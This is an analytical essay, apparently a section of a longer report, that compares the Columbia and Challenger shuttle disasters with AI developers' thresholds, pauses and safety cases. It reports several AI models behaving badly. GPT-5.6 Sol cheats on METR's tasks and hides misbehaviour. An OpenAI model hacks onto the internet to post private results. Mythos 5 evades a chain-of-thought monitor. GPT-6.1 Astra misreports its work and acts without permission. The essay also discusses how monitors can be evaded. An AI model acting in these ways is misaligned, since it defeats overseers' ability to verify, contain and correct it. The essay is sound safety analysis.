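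The argument works for errors that people can recognize from the result. Anyone who read the 2019 model's output could see that something had gone wrong, without knowing about signs or penalties. But Ziegler and colleagues had a less obvious failure in the same project, when they trained models to summarize texts and told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for online posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Most of its summaries were accurate, and raters preferred them to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying because that was quick. Neither the code nor the summaries looked broken, and the team did not notice the problem in time to penalize it.

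An error in implementing a safety technique can be even harder to notice. Suppose researchers invent a reliable deception detector that reads a model's internal activity but works only if developers never train against it. A configuration mistake then adds the detector's output to the reward. The model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. Either way, the detector stops raising alarms, which is the result the developers hoped for.

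A team that later found its model deceptive might well conclude that its deception detector had never worked, because someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell a bug from a failure of theory. The remaining risk depends on how well tests expose faulty models. Suppose that 5% of careful attempts to apply a sound technique contain a serious bug. If tests expose nine out of ten of the faulty models, about 0.5% of the models that pass are faulty. If faulty models pass as often as sound ones, the figure is still 5%. The calculation would be the same if the 5% were the chance that the technique itself was wrong.

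Implementation errors could therefore lead to catastrophe even after researchers had solved alignment, if verification remained weak. This strengthens the case for the operational view, but it also partly supports the unsolved-science view, because better verification would expose many of the bugs. People would still have to carry out that verification correctly, and in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises somebody had set up the test itself wrongly.

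The distinction still matters for repairs, because developers can fix a bug and train the model again, but if the theory is wrong, the corrected code will produce the same problem. After the July incidents, Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training data and in its models back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments did not directly encourage it, and additional alignment training reduced it. Yet Anthropic had suggested in August that the incidents were at least partly related to its failure to remove every flawed environment. Even with full access to its own models and records, the company could not say how much of the problem came from faulty execution and how much from the training method.

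### What ordinary software practice would catch

Routine checks could have caught several of these errors. A programmer could have found the 2019 bug by running the scoring code on one text that people liked and one that they hated, and checking which got the higher reward. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line. Any rater who saw the explicit text could then have halted the training while the researchers slept, even without understanding the bug.

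A program could have detected the open internet connection just as easily by trying to contact an outside address before each exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way. Engineers can guard against running the wrong version of a model by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

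Random inspection would probably have caught the chain-of-thought error. If graders could see the reasoning in 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 episodes would have about a one in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of including none of them. The inspector would have to read exactly what the grader received, not just the model's answer. Inspection works poorly for rarer faults. If the error affected one episode in 10,000, a sample of 100 would miss it 99% of the time. Engineers could catch more of these errors with an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the score changes.

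All these checks require someone to know the right answer in advance. A programmer knows that a good text should score higher than a bad one, but cannot list every way a more capable model might cheat on an exercise. Review by people and other models only partly solves this problem. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training too long. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the July incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

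Safety measures can also introduce errors. Anthropic built a classifier that stops a model when it tries to escape from a test. Before using a similar classifier in reinforcement learning, the company had to modify it so that training would not reward the model for evading detection. An engineer who used the original version in training could have taught the model to evade the classifier without seeing any error message.

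## Ambiguous threats and undefined criteria of failure

A programmer who knows the right answer can tell when a check has failed, but managers often have to act on less information. *Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) examines how organizations respond to ambiguous threats, signals that may or may not foretell a disaster. Its main case is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. According to a CBS News summary of the article, people tend to play down such signals because they dismiss data that contradict what they already believe. The drug company Merck did this with early, unclear data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

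### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, damaging its heat shield. The shuttle broke up during re-entry 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had started with a clear criterion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that the original design rules prohibited debris from the critical zone of the tank. The heat shield only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds of energy. The analysts' estimates of size, density and speed imply that the piece that hit Columbia carried roughly 14,000 foot-pounds, about two million times as much. The glancing angle of the strike could not have brought the impact within the limit.

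The first shuttle flight, in 1981, had already broken the rule, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept hitting shuttles, and the shuttles kept landing safely. Managers came to regard the strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning damage to repair before the next flight. The vocabulary may have encouraged this view. Miller reports in *Ambiguous Threats* that Amy Edmondson, who co-wrote the 2006 article, pointed out at a workshop that "foam" does not sound frightening and that a "shuttle" sounds routine.

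NASA's official labels did not prevent this drift. Managers could call a hazard an "accepted risk" or "not a safety-of-flight issue", and both definitions required that the threat be "known and understood". After a foam loss in 1992, one NASA office chose the first label and another chose the second. Under those definitions, neither office should have used its label, because NASA could not explain why large pieces came off the left side of one fitting on the tank but, as far as anyone had seen, never off the right.

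In October 2002, foam from the same fitting damaged a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Under NASA's rules, if managers declared an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The photo analysts recommended declaring one. The managers instead asked for a study of the cause, and its due date slipped until after Columbia's planned return. At the review for the next flight, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam loss would not happen again. The Board later found that this fitting had shed foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

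So NASA already had the kind of rule that a defender of the operational view would recommend, one that put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. The managers avoided the rule by leaving the strike on Columbia out of the category that triggered it. In *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, Dunbar and Garud argue that the strike was hard to classify partly because people were using two criteria, safety and the schedule. NASA wanted to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004 and had no slack left in its plans.

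During Columbia's flight, analysts estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's tiles. Crater had been tested on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. The formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers assumed the real damage would be less severe, because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They reasoned similarly about the leading edge of the wing. A formula based on tests with ice predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice.

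Those engineers knew they were uncertain and wanted pictures of the wing. NASA staff made three separate requests for them. One manager called the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the effort stopped. She had told colleagues that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. The Board later described a rescue and repair that might have brought the crew home. It also found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, so that engineers had to show the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would obtain the pictures they needed as evidence.

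The blog post *rapid experimentation* (2008) quotes the 2006 article, which recommends responding to ambiguous threats with quick exploratory experiments. One NASA engineer did this on his own initiative. He and a colleague discussed simulating a landing with two flat tires, but at first ruled it out because the management team had not formally requested it. They then looked into using the simulator after hours, since astronauts were training in it, and he eventually ran the simulations. The Board criticized how the results were shared, because the favourable ones went to a wide audience while he shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers.

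### How developers word their thresholds

Some of a nuclear reactor's safety limits are specific numbers. For example, American regulations require operators of common reactor types to calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get if the reactor lost its cooling water. The result must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. At higher temperatures the metal reacts quickly with steam, which heats it further and makes it brittle. Engineers may disagree about the calculation, but they agree that a result above the limit is a failure.

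AI developers mostly have to describe their limits in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI defines the thresholds in more detail for each kind of ability, but someone still has to judge how much amplification matters and whether the remaining risk is small enough.

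Anthropic's wording has left similar room for judgement. In 2025, one threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. That May, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached this threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly states that the company is "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

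A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is only reporting uncertainty, and what it must do next depends on its rule for applying safeguards. An unclear test result triggers safeguards if the company must apply them unless it can rule the danger out, but not if it must apply them only once a test demonstrates the danger. Under OpenAI's framework, a company that took the cautious approach to the Critical threshold would have to apply safeguards to a model while still developing it, possibly against a danger that turned out not to exist. It would not have to stop development unless those safeguards were inadequate.

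### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. On its usual testing software, it caught Sol cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement came to depend on what METR did with such attempts:

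| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so whether the model's time horizon is longer or shorter than these tasks depends on how cheating is scored. In Sol's case, discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

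None of the three scoring rules is simply correct. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding a hidden answer is a skill that matters to anyone worried about hacking. METR also notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably a reasonable judgement, but METR was relying on background expectations after its own measurements had not settled the question, much as the engineers did with Crater. Unlike the engineers, whose uncertainty never fully reached the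 people in charge, METR published all three numbers and its reasons for distrusting them.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If far fewer incidents were reported for future models, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection rather than to behave better. METR thinks investigators could not tell which had happened from ordinary testing before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

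### Vague criteria on the two views

On the unsolved-science view, developers use vague criteria because they lack the knowledge to write better ones. Engineers could set a temperature limit for reactor fuel because they had studied how the metal behaves in steam. Nobody has a comparable account of which measurable property of a model leads to a loss of control, so a developer who wrote down an exact limit would largely be guessing. The measurement of Sol supports this view, because METR did not trust its result of 11.3 hours even though it had settled on the scoring rule in advance.

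Those who see the risk as operational reply that an organization can write precise rules about its own evidence even when it cannot write them about the danger. NASA didn't need to know how strong the wing was to see that a piece of 1,200 cubic inches was far outside the range in which anyone had tested Crater. It could have required pictures of any strike outside that range. Such a rule would have needed no new science, and no engineer would have had to win an argument with a manager to get the pictures.

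A developer could do something similar before testing a model like Sol. Suppose it sets an illustrative limit of 40 hours and decides to treat a model as over the limit whenever reasonable scoring methods disagree about whether it is. The standard reading of 11.3 hours is below the limit and the other two are above it, so the developer would apply its stronger safeguards until somebody built a test that resolved the disagreement. It would also have to decide beforehand who could declare the disagreement resolved, and on what evidence.

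If tests of most new models give unclear results, this cautious rule will restrict most new models, including many harmless ones. Managers with a deadline would then be tempted to do what NASA did and classify unclear results as something else. People would be more likely to follow the rule if whoever classified the results was not also responsible for the schedule.

### Pachocki's proposal for limits based on perplexity

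In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A shared limit would address a weakness in OpenAI's own framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

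Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\quad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

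A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its internal code. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

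This measure avoids the problem METR had with Sol, because a model only predicting text has no task to cheat on. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called the measure a natural metric for limits of this kind, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, since the companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so the sum above is 200 for both. If one company's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities will be 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft avoided these problems by using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer, and reported 0.819 for its own model. Companies could also divide the sum by the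 length of the text in bytes, but they would still need test data that none of them had trained on.

It is much less clear whether perplexity tracks danger. Perplexity measures pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that it misses later gains, such as those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into post-training, where models often learn to exploit their rewards. The Opus-class model that Anthropic trained on 80 flawed environments became much more dangerous through reinforcement learning, and a score taken after pretraining could not have shown this.

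*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the one whose best guess is correct more often. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each question, so it gets all ten right with a log-perplexity of 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth. It gets the tenth wrong, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.10.

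Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in response to OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki concedes something similar and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. He also says that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A step from 0.70 to 0.68 could therefore matter more than the step from 0.99 to 0.91.

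The proposal is still useful if people treat the limit as the point where their experience ends, rather than where danger begins. If a model scores lower than any that researchers have studied, its developer knows that the model is outside the tested range, as the engineers using Crater should have known in their case. The developer can stop there without knowing what the next model would do, provided it also watches for large gains from post-training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

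Deciding when to go further is harder, because the condition for lifting even an exact limit could remain as vague as "sufficiently minimize". Pachocki's example of a milestone is developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Somebody would have to judge whether the new monitor worked on models that might be trying to evade it, which would require the verification methods that are missing according to the unsolved-science view.

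NASA's history suggests how developers might lift the limit without meeting the condition. Under the agency's definitions, even a result outside the permitted limits could count as "in-family", or within experience, once the shuttle program approved it. After enough safe landings, managers treated foam strikes as familiar even though nobody could explain them. A developer that ran a model beyond the agreed limit for six months without an incident might reason the same way. To prevent this, the rule would have to require an explanation of why nothing had gone wrong, since a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour would also go six months without a visible incident.

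## Decisions to train, release or stop

People who think catastrophic AI risk comes from operational failure can accept that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe, because organizations still decide whether to build and release one. On this view, organizations need the discipline to notice that they lack this knowledge and to hold back until they have it.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows how an organization can fail to meet this seemingly modest demand even when its engineers object.

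### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside a booster pushed its joints slightly open, and the rubber had to spring outward in a fraction of a second to keep the gap closed. Rubber springs back slowly when it is cold. In 1985 Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had compressed O-rings between plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

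The forecast for launch day implied that the O-rings would be at about 29 degrees. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 degrees, and on that flight hot gas had blown past a seal and left black soot behind it. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53 degrees or warmer. They had trouble proving that cold was to blame, because gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75 degrees.

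The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all 24 earlier flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be only about one in 300. NASA and Thiokol already had these records, but nobody on the call had combined them.

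NASA's booster manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to recommend the launch while their engineers still objected. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night his side had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because no shuttle had flown with O-rings that cold. NASA should have treated this lack of experience as a reason to wait, not as a weakness in the engineers' case.

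After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch had mostly followed NASA's rules, including the rule that engineers must support a recommendation with data. In her account, the mistake built up over years through what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal something that their own design had ruled out. She disagreed with the popular view that managers knew the danger and overruled their engineers to keep to a schedule. The commission had come close to that view when it concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

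Hot gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the designers had expected no erosion. Engineers studied the damage, worked out how much more the seal could lose before it leaked, and judged the next flight acceptable. They did the same after each new case, and counted the previous approval as part of the evidence. Officials claimed a safety factor of three, because gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius and tests showed that a ring failed only when it was cut through a whole radius. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood what controlled the depth of the damage, so nobody could say that the next flight would stay within the margin.

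The two accounts suggest different remedies. Giving engineers a veto would have been enough if managers simply overruled them, but if Vaughan is right, the engineers would still have approved most of the earlier flights. Her account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the simpler story. But several engineers objected the night before the fatal launch, and a veto would have saved that crew, regardless of what the engineers had approved before.

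The Challenger disaster is strong evidence that decisions can determine the outcome even when knowledge is incomplete. NASA didn't need a theory of how cold affects rubber seals to prevent it, because it could have waited for a warmer day. For AI developers, a delay helps only if people use the time to learn something or build better protection.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

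The exception could cover most situations in which a pause would matter. Amodei later wrote, in an essay covered by ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months does not count as a significant lead, the policy will almost never require a pause. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that Anthropic is not alone in loosening its commitments and that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, then moved them as competition grew.

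### OpenAI's pauses and releases

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July it took an internal model offline to build new safeguards. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. No customer had used the model, so a decision about release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

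OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It held its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. During this period it also isolated research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

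One of the new rules puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Boisjoly thought it should be. If the monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the report is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

Apollo Research's tests had been inconclusive, so Astra's alignment was still unverified when OpenAI released it in early September. Holding the model back would have been expensive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips.

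In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained why it released the model. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and set up monitors that automatically stop suspicious activity. OpenAI judged that these safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but conceded that monitoring cannot replace alignment as models become more capable. This is a reasonable way to release a model whose most likely failures are leaked files or unauthorized purchases. It would offer much less protection against a model that could get past all the safeguards at once.

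David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay about his resignation on 3 October. He complained that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

On 20 September a research model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet, even though OpenAI had strengthened its network controls in August. A new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

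A week later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model.

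The cancellation shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of alignment tests. But this was an easy case, because the test results were clear and the same faults would have annoyed customers. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The unsolved-science view is mainly about models that pass their tests while hiding their faults, and OpenAI's staff would have had no comparable reason to hold back such a model.

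### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic came closer to that harder case on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. He said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

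Six weeks is short for a research problem that people have not solved in many years, but it is longer by the industry's standards. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now represents about as much progress as 12 weeks did then. The delay covers only pretraining, so other work can continue.

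Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new advanced model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to stop each improvement from feeding immediately into the next. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

Suppose that a company finishes a new model every 60 days. If it waits 14 days before using each one, the new model can help build its successor for the remaining 46. If it waits 60 days, the successor is finished before the new model can help, so each model is built with help from the one two generations earlier. The shorter wait gives people two weeks to look for problems, but it keeps most of the acceleration that comes from using each model to build the next.

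Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. These steps fall short of stopping AI development, which Amodei writes is neither feasible nor desirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, whereas under the rule Boisjoly had expected, a company would stop until somebody showed that it could build AI safely.

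In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticizes the belief behind this position, that good execution and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate for much stronger ones.

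### How a safety case works

Several of these decisions depended on a judgement that the safeguards were good enough. A safety case puts that judgement in writing so that others can challenge it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other hazardous industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

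The author starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. Each of those needs evidence, and also an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Apollo Research is now assessing four claims of this sort at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They could support a main claim that a model will not covertly work against its developers:

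- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control. Assessors can look for such incentives in training data, scoring rules and records of changes. Anthropic's experience with flawed training environments shows how easily a company can create one by accident.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion. The evidence is a large number of runs with little or no misbehaviour, together with an argument that the model would act the same way outside a test. Evaluation awareness weakens that argument.
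- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence comes from the company's monitoring records.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion. Testers can tell a model to hide its intentions and count how often the monitors catch it.

A clean record from internal use is weak evidence that a model has not attempted sabotage unless the monitor would probably have caught it. Suppose a model attempts sabotage five times and a monitor has an 80% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that all five escape notice is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000, so a clean record is good evidence that the model made no such attempts. If the monitor catches only 10% of attempts, the chance is 0.9^5, or 59%, and a clean record is very weak evidence. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but a model that has found a way around the monitor may escape detection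 every time.

OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, so the claim about detection would be the hardest part of this case to support for a similar model. Readers can see this problem when the claims are written out, but would miss it if the company said only that it has tested the model extensively and monitors it.

### What OpenAI requires between stages

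On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover how developers align, contain and monitor the model and check its training environments. They also call for written dissents, in which staff imagine how the run could fail, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

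By November OpenAI was describing some of this as current practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. Before Astra's internal use, it had introduced a "blocking" alignment test, which a model must pass before staff can use it. As models gain wider access to tools and data, the company relies more on their alignment.

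The requirements are best supported during research, when isolation can contribute more to safety. By the time a model reaches the public, mistakes can affect the most people and isolation contributes the least. The requirements then depend heavily on alignment, which developers find the hardest property to verify.

The reviews also leave the final decision with people who want the product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the internal safety group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees them. Mowshowitz wants more people to have a veto over training, including the board and ordinary technical staff. Vaughan's history suggests that this would help only if some of those people had not grown used to the same anomalies. At NASA, officials at each of several levels of flight review signed off.

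### Whether AI developers misuse the method

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers had adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Their main objection is to the timing. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they take the system out of service, so a hazard they identify early can change what they build. Alignment researchers have mostly written about safety cases that a developer would make for a finished model it wanted to deploy.

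A safety case for an AI model tends to argue that the model is safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which people trust because the makers took decisions throughout the design that made an accident less likely. The makers also test the engines, but they would not rest their argument on test aircraft not having crashed. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include leaving weapons-related material out of the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

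They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument connecting the two. Another paper suggests that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for weaker systems. They disagree, and think such arguments probably matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company already wanted to do.

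AI developers who do not use the methods that made safety cases work in nuclear power and aviation cannot cite those industries' records as a reason to trust their own safety cases. OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this problem, because they apply before and during training and cover the training environments as well as the finished model. But starting earlier does not give engineers the knowledge they lack. An engine designer can calculate how much stronger a blade will be with added metal, while an AI developer often cannot predict how changing a training environment will affect a model's motives.

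### Safety cases when the science is missing

A developer can make some safety cases without knowing how to align a model, because those cases don't depend on the model's goals. For example, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that it has no physical connection to anything it could damage.

These arguments stop being valid as models improve. During OpenAI's testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a web page away from the rest of the computer. A software barrier that would have contained an earlier model may not contain one that can do this. Disconnecting the model from the network works for longer, but customers have little use for a model with no contact with the outside world.

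Whoever writes the safety case for a very capable model with wide access would have to argue that its good behaviour in tests will continue in untested situations. In an ordinary safety case, that argument comes from an understanding of the mechanism. Without that understanding, the argument is missing, however much evidence the case contains. More test runs would not supply it, for the same reason that more pressure cycles in testing would not have saved the Comet airliner.

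A safety case that is too incomplete to justify a large training run can still justify a small, isolated one, which is much easier to argue for. In August, OpenAI trained on a small scale to gather evidence before it restarted its largest run. If the evidence never becomes good enough for the next step, that is a reason not to take it. So safety cases are useful even if the unsolved-science view is right, provided that a company stops the run when it can't complete one. A company that treats the standard as a goal rather than a requirement can record the gap in its case as a remaining risk and continue.

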